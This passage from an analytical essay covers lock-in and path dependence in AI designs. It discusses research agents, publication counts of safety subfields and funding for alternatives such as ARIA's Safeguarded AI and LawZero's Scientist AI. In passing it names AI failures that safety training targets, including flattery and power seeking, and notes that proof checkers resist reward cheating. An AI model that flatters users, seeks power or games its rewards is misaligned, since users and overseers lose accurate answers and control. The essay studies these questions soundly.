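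The results help some alternatives more than others. Agentless benefits directly, since a more honest language model gives more honest answers inside a fixed pipeline. Scientist AI might benefit from methods for reading a network's internal activity, but training against flattery is less relevant to it because LawZero hopes Scientist AI's predictor will never pick up that habit. Verifiable designs need better written specifications of harm, and work on flattery contributes almost nothing to those.

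So safety research can strengthen the dominant design's position while making it safer. A regulator who asked for evidence would find many tests and known remedies for agents and very few for Scientist AI, regardless of which was safer. In the basic model, past research makes later research more productive but doesn't affect how safe a design appears, so the model omits this effect. Gans's model comes closer to capturing it, since a design that nobody studies keeps its original probability of harm.

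If this work makes agents safe enough, neglecting alternative designs does society little harm. That argument is good for failures that researchers can already test for. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. If agents turned out to be dangerous in such a way, existing methods might not help, and the alternatives would be undeveloped. This is the best reason to fund some safety research that doesn't depend on the dominant design.

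### How neural networks displaced symbolic AI

The history of AI is also the best evidence against permanent lock-in. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a computer to follow. Symbolic AI had better programming languages and most of the trained students. Even the specialized computers of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine and the machines from Japan's "fifth generation" project, mostly suited logic programs. Yet neural networks, which only a minority of researchers worked on for decades, eventually became the dominant approach.

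But by Hooker's account, neural networks gained wide acceptance only about three decades after their main algorithms were developed. Their progress also depended on gamers, who had no interest in AI but paid for the development of GPUs, much as buyers of camcorders and phones paid for the development of the batteries used in today's electric cars. Researchers working on a neglected AI design can't count on another market to fund the technology they need.

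It is also unclear how much of the delay lock-in caused. In the 1990s, engineers built chips for neural networks, but each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Even a well-funded programme might have achieved little with the computers of the time. If so, researchers had good reason to prefer symbolic AI in 1985, and moved to neural networks once these became practical.

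### New architectures since 2024

The dominant design has changed a good deal. In late 2023, a recurrent network called Mamba raised hopes that language models could do without attention, which needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer. The early models were hard to build and did less well at larger sizes. Hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with some attention, have since become common. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 138 open models, of which 23 have linear-attention layers (a recurrent form of attention that needs less computation) and nine have layers of Mamba's general type, together about 23%. These 32 models include large ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Only one model on the list, xLSTM 7B, has no attention at all.

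There is other evidence that developers are trying more kinds of network. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found that attention designs were diversifying. Companies often keep the structure of closed models secret, but Interconnects guessed in early 2026 that there was about an even chance of a leading closed model using recurrent layers.

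Text diffusion is a larger departure, because the model refines many words of a draft at once instead of writing them in order. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says researchers might neglect it because chips are better suited to transformers. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* includes it among the alternatives, but says the largest and most capable open models still write in order. Raschka's list of 138 models sorts them by attention mechanism, so it can't show how far diffusion has spread since.

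Researchers will therefore replace an important part of the leading design within about three years if the replacement is better. But the hybrids are still large networks trained end to end, and developers can use them as agents like any others. They also save developers memory and computing power immediately, while a design that is easier to inspect or prove correct offers no such quick saving. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka asks whether seven years of refinements since the original GPT have changed the foundations or merely polished them. The changes that matter for safety would be to what the system may do and how far people can check it, and hybrids affect neither.

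### AI that does research

In the basic model the number of researchers is fixed, but AI that does research removes this limit. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the others. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

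The agents also beat people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, which could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people could not revise their ideas. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

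The agents also tended to settle on one approach. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. But they did switch to preference optimisation for two types of failure once it worked better. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged novel, the agents produced methods rated more original than the human ideas. In open-ended tests, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery.

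Judging which direction is worth pursuing is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI-written safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and then rescore the proposals. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions, a task closer to choosing between AI designs. The test measures agreement with experts, who may all favor the same fashionable ideas.

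A much larger study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found little useful originality. It gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The models repeated themselves when free to choose a topic. In one area, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. The number rose to 192 when Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let the agents read one another's work.

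Eleven reviewers then rated a sample without knowing who or what had written each item. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, AI proposals that resembled a human paper scored 54, those that resembled none scored 47, and human papers scored about 70. The unusual proposals looked like weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed. However, the reviewers judged the ideas without testing them, and the study didn't include the strongest models.

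### Whether cheap research labour widens the search

AI agents could make it cheaper to explore a wider range of designs. If an alternative design needed 10,000 hours of routine research, people at $150 an hour would cost $1.5 million and agents at $4 an hour would cost $40,000. A small laboratory could afford the agents, as long as they did comparable work per hour and the experiments were inexpensive. Agents can also write the missing software and proofs that used to hold back unfamiliar designs. The IdeaTaste results suggest that agents explore narrowly partly because of their instructions, so a funder who wanted broad exploration could assign the topics.

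However, AI agents make the most reliable progress where benchmarks and literature already exist, and the dominant design has more of both. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI may make existing approaches so productive that they become harder to abandon. If research labour becomes nearly free, computing power for experiments also becomes the scarce resource, and companies will probably use it for the products that earn most.

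The second argument seems stronger for companies, and the first for public funders and non-profits. A larger supply of researchers doesn't by itself change which design is more profitable, so a company has no new reason to move its agents to Scientist AI. But a funder who already wants to develop an alternative can now do far more with the same money. That funder would still need people to choose research directions and write tests for designs that have none.

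### How to measure lock-in

Automated researchers also make it possible to measure path dependence by experiment. A laboratory could give identical teams of agents the same computing budget, assign some to improve a general agent and others to improve a fixed pipeline, and vary how much earlier work on general agents each team could use. Suppose withholding half of that work slowed progress on general agents by 43% and progress on pipelines by 13%. In the basic model, these figures correspond to a δ of 0.6. Whether that is high enough for lock-in depends on how readily customers switch between the two designs, which would require separate evidence.

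Chen and colleagues have run a crude version of this experiment for a single design. When they removed the shared literature review, the agents' improvement on flattery fell from 29.4% of the maximum possible to 20.7%. They ran each condition only once, and the result probably understates the value of past work, since the agents could still search the web and had learned much of the literature in training. A better experiment would withhold software and methods that appeared after that training ended.

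A temporary subsidy would test for lock-in outside the laboratory. A government might fund research on an alternative until it overtook the dominant design, then stop. If researchers gradually returned to the old balance between the two, there was no lock-in. If they stayed with the alternative, and neither customers' preferences nor the quality of the available ideas had otherwise changed, past research was probably keeping them there, as it may now be keeping them on agents.

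## What the counts of publications show

Until someone runs such tests, the main evidence on how AI research divides between designs comes from counts of published papers. Nobody appears to have counted papers on the four alternative designs, but existing counts do measure how varied AI research is and how much of it concerns safety.

### Three measures of variety

Klinger and colleagues made the best-known count. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. They picked out the AI papers by the site's subject categories and by typical AI vocabulary. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same papers, found more than 550 usable topics.

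They measured variety in three ways. Suppose a field has 100 papers, each about agents, chatbots or proof systems. Agents and chatbots often appear in the same paper, so the distance between them is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Proof systems rarely appear with either, so their distance from each is 0.9.

- Balance measures how evenly the papers divide between topics. One version is the chance that two papers picked at random have different topics.
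- Weitzman's measure ignores the number of papers and looks only at how different the topics are. It joins the most similar topics first, then joins that group to the next topic, and adds up the distances at which they join.
- The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. It is the average distance between two papers picked at random.

| The field's 100 papers | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
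| 50 on agents, 50 on chatbots | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 50 on agents, 50 on proof systems | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 98 on agents, 1 on chatbots, 1 on proof systems | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

The last row is what people fear for AI. The alternative still exists, so Weitzman's measure is high, but almost nobody works on it.

### A stall after 2017

Measured by balance and Rao-Stirling, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. By Weitzman's measure, it mostly rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic model, another way of finding AI papers, and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline. Overall, the findings are closer to a stall than to the narrowing raised as a question in the paper's title.

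Topic counts are only weak evidence about designs, because many of the topics are applications, such as medical scans or online advertising. The variety of topics rose fastest in the years when neural networks took over AI, probably because researchers were trying them on many new subjects. Meanwhile, topics linked to symbolic methods declined. So the variety of topics can rise while the variety of designs falls. Klinger and colleagues also accept that some variety has little use, for example when academics keep using old methods because they lack the skills or computers for new ones.

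Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, put the turning point earlier. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality in the size of the topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. They suggest this change may be due to the rise of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). They see their result as agreeing with Klinger and colleagues, but the two studies find opposite trends from 2012 to 2017, perhaps because they use very different collections of papers.

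Zhou and colleagues also found that a country was more likely to start specialising in a topic if it already specialised in related ones, meaning topics that tend to share authors. This kind of path dependence is a good reason to expect a country strong in agents to stick to agents and related topics. But the finding concerns where research happens, and the world as a whole could still change direction if other countries moved first.

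### Company research

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 and found that those with at least one company author were less varied than the rest on every version of all three measures. A second comparison, of 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusted for how much each one published and gave a weaker result. Companies' research was less varied in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

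MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the least varied research, along with Google and Microsoft, though these estimates are imprecise. The important divide may therefore be between the leading laboratories and everyone else, more than between companies and universities.

Papers involving companies received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. After adjusting for year, topic and the number of institutions involved, they still received about 2.1 times as many. A few heavily cited papers account for much of the average, since the typical paper in both groups had one citation or none. More citations don't prove that companies steer other people's research, because researchers also cite papers they simply find useful. Klinger and colleagues leave that question open.

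Companies focused on reinforcement learning, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips. Universities did relatively more on health, law and evolutionary methods, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection. Companies were therefore already favouring one part of today's dominant design. But hardly anyone was selling general agents in 2020, so the study can't show how companies and universities have divided research since those agents came to market.

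### The rise of language models

More recent data come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which uses keywords extracted from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword until 2022. In 2025, 3,720 did, about 19% of the total. The number of papers on reinforcement learning rose from 138 to 1,202, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the topic's share only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

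Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at the main conference on language. However, they didn't calculate any of the three measures of variety. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, older topics still had many papers even as their share fell. Results for single topics can also depend on the method. Khanbayov and Kurban find steady growth in work on graph neural networks, which process data about connections, while *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that this work was flat or declining.

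The keywords in these counts are a poor guide to designs. Four overlapping keywords for agents total just over 150 papers in 2025, less than 1% of all papers, although agents are the product companies are most eager to sell. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model before it answers, grew from 22 papers in 2024 to 97 in 2025. In the simplest version, ordinary code always does the lookup, which makes it a scaffolded design. In other versions, the model decides what to look up and when. Scaffolded designs, one of the alternatives, may therefore be getting a fair amount of research under another name, but we can't tell how much from the keyword.

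Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared papers by their full text instead of by topic labels. They counted how often each scientific term appeared in each paper, then calculated the distance between the two papers in each of 100,000 random pairs per discipline and year. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common.

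Two random papers have very little in common, so the average distance is close to 1. Between 2015 and 2025, it fell by 0.016 in computer science, from about 0.98, and barely changed in mathematics and physics. The fall began long before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed a little since 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI. The term "large language models" was not among the thousand most common in 2015 but ranked 21st in 2025.

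But the data cover all of computer science, and AI's share of it has grown a great deal. Suppose the average distance is 0.95 between two AI papers and 0.99 between any other pair. If AI grew from 30% to 55% of computer science, the overall average would fall by about 0.009 even if AI research itself had not narrowed. That is more than half of the observed change.

### Safety's share of AI papers

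Safety research has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model sorted them by title and abstract into papers mainly about AI safety, about reliability and explanation, about ethics and fairness, or about none of these. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety.

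| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the growth came from outside the specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to such an organisation or its funders. In 2026, a search of 954 papers found a link in only 150, though it will have missed some links. Ordinary AI researchers evidently move into safety when it becomes important or fashionable.

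The classifier also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. These are the four largest and the five smallest:

| Subfield | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work inside | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
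| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models trained to misbehave so that people can study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Help that AI might give to makers of biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 |

A second count had similar results. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, mainly to find out how safety research treats racial harm. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of them. The two counts aren't fully independent, because the second includes the three conferences in the first and both used DeepSeek models as classifiers.

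### The missing category

None of the 17 subfields, and none of Silva's 19, is devoted to verifiable, modular or non-agentic designs. Neither list has a subfield for fixed pipelines, although some work on control restricts agents in a similar way. Research in the big subfields is mostly on the models that companies already build. Most of the growth in safety research may therefore have come from work on making the dominant design safe. Like the car patents for fuel-saving combustion engines, such work could do a lot of good without advancing the alternatives.

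The lack of a category for alternative designs doesn't prove that few papers study them. A classifier that had to choose among these subfields would probably put OpenAI's sparse networks under interpretability and might put removable modules under safeguards. Other relevant papers may not be counted as safety research. Agentless, for example, would probably fall into the general class because its purpose is to repair software. Much of the work on machine-checked proofs would probably fall there too. Counting only the papers labelled "safety" could therefore badly underestimate research on the alternatives.

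Counts can also overstate the amount of work on alternative designs. Some interpretability research may eventually make modular systems easier to build, but a paper that explains one neuron in an ordinary language model is not research on a modular design. Anyone who counted all interpretability research as work on alternatives would find hundreds of papers and wrongly conclude that alternatives were not neglected.

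### How far to trust the numbers

Classification errors can't easily explain the growth of safety research. Even if all nine papers labeled as safety research in 2019 were mistakes, the classifier would have mislabeled only about one paper in 300. At that rate, it would have mislabeled about 40 papers in 2026, when it labeled 999 as safety research. But its error rate may have risen, because authors now have more reason to mention safety in an abstract, whatever the paper is about.

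Silva had a second language model repeat part of the classification. The two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper as possible safety or ethics research, and in 85% on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count. Most papers passed the second test, so the models would often have agreed on it by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on that test was 0.46. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73% of cases.

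The definition of safety affects the counts far more than these errors do. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. Silva found 900 for 2020 to 2024. The Observatory searched a much wider range of publications, and its American total grew by only 66% over its six years, so the rate of growth also depends on what one counts. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), used a definition that includes robustness and explanation and found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers. Safe reinforcement learning is prominent in the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews, but it isn't a separate subfield in the two conference counts.

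Conference papers also leave out work that companies don't publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company wanted to protect its lead. Of the 1,178 papers they classed as safety and reliability research, only four dealt with moderation and filtering, the software around a model that blocks harmful requests and answers. Companies routinely use such software, so there must be much unpublished work on it. The same could be true of permission rules and other restrictive parts of scaffolded designs.

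A count also gives every paper the same weight. One paper that made formal specifications of harm easy to write might do more for verifiable designs than a hundred that each improved a benchmark score slightly. Weighting papers by citations corrects this poorly, because a paper on a popular design has more potential readers to cite it. Quality scores from a language model can be biased by topic too. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from health and life science journals. One gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than the other did, so at least one of them must have been biased.

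Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't be enough to work out how much research there should be. In the earlier example with a tenfold lead and a modest externality, market incentives led about 14% of researchers to work on the alternative, when 22% would have been best. Someone who saw the 14% without knowing the size of the externality couldn't tell that it was too low. Silva found only two papers on control and one on biorisk, but these topics may not be neglected. Companies and governments may do most of that work privately, partly because publishing details about biological weapons would be dangerous.

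### A count that would answer the question

A better count would start with all AI papers and classify each one separately by which design it improves and by whether it is mainly about safety, performance or cost. A paper could count toward more than one design. The classifier would need the full text, because abstracts often omit whether code or the model determines the next step. The count should also include preprints, technical reports and published software.

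Counts of rare categories need especially careful checking. If 1,000 of 100,000 papers concerned alternative designs, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly accepted 1% of the others would report 900 real cases and 990 false ones, for a total nearly double the true number. Researchers could correct this by reading random samples of the accepted and rejected papers to estimate both kinds of error. The sample of rejected papers would have to be large, since few of them would be about alternatives.

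This would show whether the alternatives get little published research and whether their share is rising. To test for path dependence, researchers could copy the study of car patents by recording each laboratory's past papers on every design, then checking how its new papers responded to an outside change in incentives. One such change would be a government programme that paid for verified software in some countries but not in others. If laboratories with many past papers on agents kept writing about agents, even when the incentives were the same, that would be evidence of path dependence, provided the laboratories hadn't differed in their interests from the start.

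Companies could fill the largest gap by reporting how they divide their research staff and computing power between the same categories, without revealing any results. Judging whether an alternative gets too little research would still require evidence of what more research on it would achieve. The tests of removable modules provide some initial evidence.

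## Where the money goes

No company or government appears to publish its AI spending by design. Such figures might be a better guide to how research divides between designs than publications, which leave out much of what companies do. Available information includes totals for data centres and chips, announcements of grants for "AI safety", and two public efforts to develop alternatives, one in Britain and one shared by Canada and Germany. The conversions to US dollars below are approximate and assume $1.33 to the pound and 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

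### What the trillions buy

The largest totals are for money that companies have promised to spend on AI infrastructure. Morgan Stanley found that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had about $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). They had about $770 billion more in debts and leases that do.

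The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gives a lower total. These totals depend on which companies and commitments they include, and a single commitment may cover many years.

Capital spending is easier to interpret because it covers a single year. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts the expected 2026 total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $745 billion. In *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, Goldman (2026) reported a little over $130 billion for one quarter. Four such quarters would total about $520 billion, so spending would have to rise considerably to reach the forecast. Adding the commitments to capital spending would double-count any data centre that a company has promised to build.

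Very little of this money goes to research; most of it pays for land, buildings, power and chips. Companies may use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to run experiments at different times. The chips can also support different AI designs. LawZero needs the same kind of computing power for Scientist AI as companies need for agents.

The share of the $745 billion that pays for research on general agents, the dominant design, is unknown, but any plausible figure is much larger than the budgets of the alternatives. A 2% share, for example, would be about $15 billion a year.

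### Money for safety research

Companies may well spend more on safety research than governments and charities do, but none of the leading developers appears to publish a total. A total would be hard to define because some work, such as training a model to ignore instructions hidden in a web page, both protects strangers and makes the product easier to sell. Some support is also given as computing power rather than money, as when Nvidia donated it to LawZero and Anthropic gave it to the GRAM researchers.

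Governments publish more about what they fund. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) describes the first round of the British institute's Alignment Project, which supports teams in eight countries with an average grant of £450,000. The projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. They include LawZero's work on Scientist AI, so at least some of this money goes to an alternative design.

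Government spending totals can easily count the same money twice. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports a contribution that could appear in both countries' figures. The British grant to LawZero could appear once as government safety funding and again as LawZero's income.

The word "safe" causes larger errors. In October 2026 a German headline announced €250 million for "safe AI". The article, Hesse's *Bundesregierung* (2026), explains that this is the upper limit of a framework contract for secure AI platform services for government bodies. The government is buying computing services, not funding research, so counting the contract as safety research would greatly overstate Germany's spending on it.

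Private donors often promise money over long periods. In September 2026, the Berlin investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). The money will arrive over three to seven years, an average of about €7 million to €17 million a year.

### ARIA's bet on guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the main public programme for verifiable designs. The programme lasts from mid-2024 to late 2027 and has a budget of £59 million (about $78 million). Its first director was David Dalrymple, who had helped propose guaranteed safe AI.

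The programme's original plan was to build an alternative to the general agent, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in areas such as energy or medicine only within mathematically proven limits. The programme would show that the gatekeeper was useful, and so help persuade governments that powerful AI should be released only behind one.

In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation that would host all of its machine learning research. ARIA made the grant conditional on strong governance, so that the organisation would stick to its public purpose. Yoshua Bengio was the programme's scientific director.

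ARIA cancelled the grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected. A dedicated team no longer seemed worth funding, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably appear "by default". Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to software for writing and checking proofs.

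*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams that began work on uses of the gatekeeper. ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it dropped the planned second phase and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a restricted system was much less risky than a general chatbot while companies might still hold back their most dangerous models, but companies released powerful models to the public sooner than it had expected.

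Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a further reason for the change: governments had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time.

| Part of the programme | Published sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | £3.5 million | Funded |
| Software tools and interfaces | £14.2 million | Funded |
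| Machine learning | £18 million | Cancelled; money moved to theory and tools |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | Eight projects chosen |

The first two sums come from ARIA (2024) and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). All four add up to £57.7 million, which leaves only £1.3 million for the nine early application teams, the social scientists and the groups that ARIA paid to prepare bids for the cancelled grant. That seems too little, so although the published sums indicate ARIA's priorities, some of them probably overlap or differ from what it finally paid.

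Results so far are modest, as expected with a year left. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The cybersecurity projects aim to produce proofs for software that people already use, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Ammann cites as a precedent for this work HACMS, an American defence programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Verified software didn't become standard afterwards because, according to Ammann, the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the system. That obstacle is unrelated to lock-in, and AI is now removing it.

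ARIA's experience is a problem for both sides of the argument about path dependence. Progress on the dominant design accomplished for free a job on which ARIA had expected to spend £18 million, and it did not make the verifiable design harder to develop. In the basic model, ideas about general agents were very useful to researchers on the verifiable design, so δ was low.

But the same progress took away the programme's chance to offer a replacement. The tools are now designed for large numbers of AI agents to write the proofs, and Dalrymple hopes that leading companies will use them to train their next models. A proof checker is a good source of training rewards because it is hard to cheat. If this works, public money meant for an alternative will also have improved the dominant design, much as research subsidies in the car industry improved combustion engines.

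A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, goes further in this direction. According to Almeida (2026), it has a budget of nearly £50 million and aims to help AI agents deal with one another securely, with provable guarantees if possible. This is research on verification, but it presupposes general agents.

### LawZero's sudden growth

LawZero began in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Bengio expected this to last about 18 months, which implies spending about $20 million a year. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the starting sum as $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. LawZero announced that a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over US$35 million.

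Government money was slow to follow. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the Canadian government had promised support before LawZero could say how much it wanted. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In September, they announced up to C$300 million (about US$220 million) in funding.

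This money has been committed but not yet paid, and "up to" means LawZero may receive less than the full amount. If all of it arrives, LawZero's total funding will be about seven times what it had raised before. The new money would last 11 years at LawZero's original rate of spending, but it will run out much sooner because training large models costs far more than the theoretical work LawZero has published so far.

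Germany is paying about €100 million, half of the joint funding with Canada, for research at a new LawZero office in Berlin, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies.

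Safety was only one of the governments' reasons. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the project as an alternative to AI agents that might prove uncontrollable. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of strengthening the country's own AI capacity and building AI "on Canadian terms". The February declaration is part of an alliance whose stated aims include reducing dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

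National ambition may be a more reliable source of money than concern for strangers. It could also help alternative designs, since a country that is behind on general agents has less to lose by backing something else. But a government that mainly wants offices and data centres at home may care less about whether the research succeeds. Governments have funded technology for their own purposes before, as when the American navy paid for light-water reactors because they fitted its submarines.

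It is also somewhat unclear what the governments have funded. Wildberger called Scientist AI an alternative to agents, but BetaKit and SiliconANGLE describe it mainly as a guardrail that checks what agents do. LawZero hopes it will be both. If only the guardrail works, the money will have made general agents safer without replacing them, which could still be an excellent use of it.

Bengio had a leading role in both ARIA's programme and LawZero, and each received public money partly because of its founder's reputation. The two grants therefore don't show independent confidence in alternative designs. Researchers might find it much harder to get even a first grant for a design without a famous advocate.

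### What private investors are buying

Investors fund unusual designs, sometimes before they have produced many results. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) describes Sooth Labs, which former Meta employees founded to build models that forecast political and market events. Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million, more than LawZero had raised from all its donors in its first year.

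A system that only makes forecasts is non-agentic, so Sooth Labs may be researching the same kind of design as LawZero. But its investors were funding better forecasts for businesses, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that they cared whether the system was safer than an agent.

Sanja Fidler, who used to lead Nvidia's AI laboratory in Toronto, raised US$90 million for a company that works on how robots deal with the physical world, according to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026). That is more than Safeguarded AI's whole budget. This kind of AI may differ a good deal internally from a language model, but a robot acts in the world, so the work doesn't clearly belong to any of the four alternatives. Unusual designs are not necessarily safer, so we would learn little about investment in safety from a list of start-ups with new architectures.

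This private money weakens the strongest version of the lock-in argument. If past research had made the dominant design unbeatable, sensible investors would never fund anything else. These investors evidently think some other approaches have a chance.

The investors may still think success is unlikely. The deal valued Sooth Labs at about $335 million including the new money, so $50 million would buy roughly 15% of the company. Suppose they saw a 5% chance that it would one day be worth $10 billion and a 95% chance that it would fail completely. Their share would have an expected value of about $75 million, ignoring later dilution, so they would invest even though they would probably lose everything. A few investments like this can exist alongside a large and lasting concentration of research on general agents.

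Venture investors fund an unconventional AI design, including a safer one, only if they expect somebody to eventually pay for it. LawZero is a non-profit and has no shares to sell them, and the harm its Scientist AI might prevent would mostly fall on people who aren't customers. Designs that mainly promise protection therefore depend on donors and governments. Venture funding for other unconventional designs is consistent with the claim that markets undervalue safety.

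### The picture by design

The table lists the largest identified sums. They cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they can't be added or compared line by line.

| Design | Largest identified funding | About | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | $745 billion | Mostly infrastructure, which could also serve other designs |
| Verifiable | ARIA's two programmes | $145 million | Much of it now pays for tools that agents use or need |
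| Non-agentic | LawZero's donors, Canada and Germany | $255 million | Most of it is a commitment of "up to" |
| Non-agentic, commercial | Sooth Labs | $50 million | Investors wanted forecasts, not safety |
| Scaffolded | No separate figure | Unknown | Companies pay for it as part of product development |
| Modular | No separate figure | Unknown | Some support comes as computing power |

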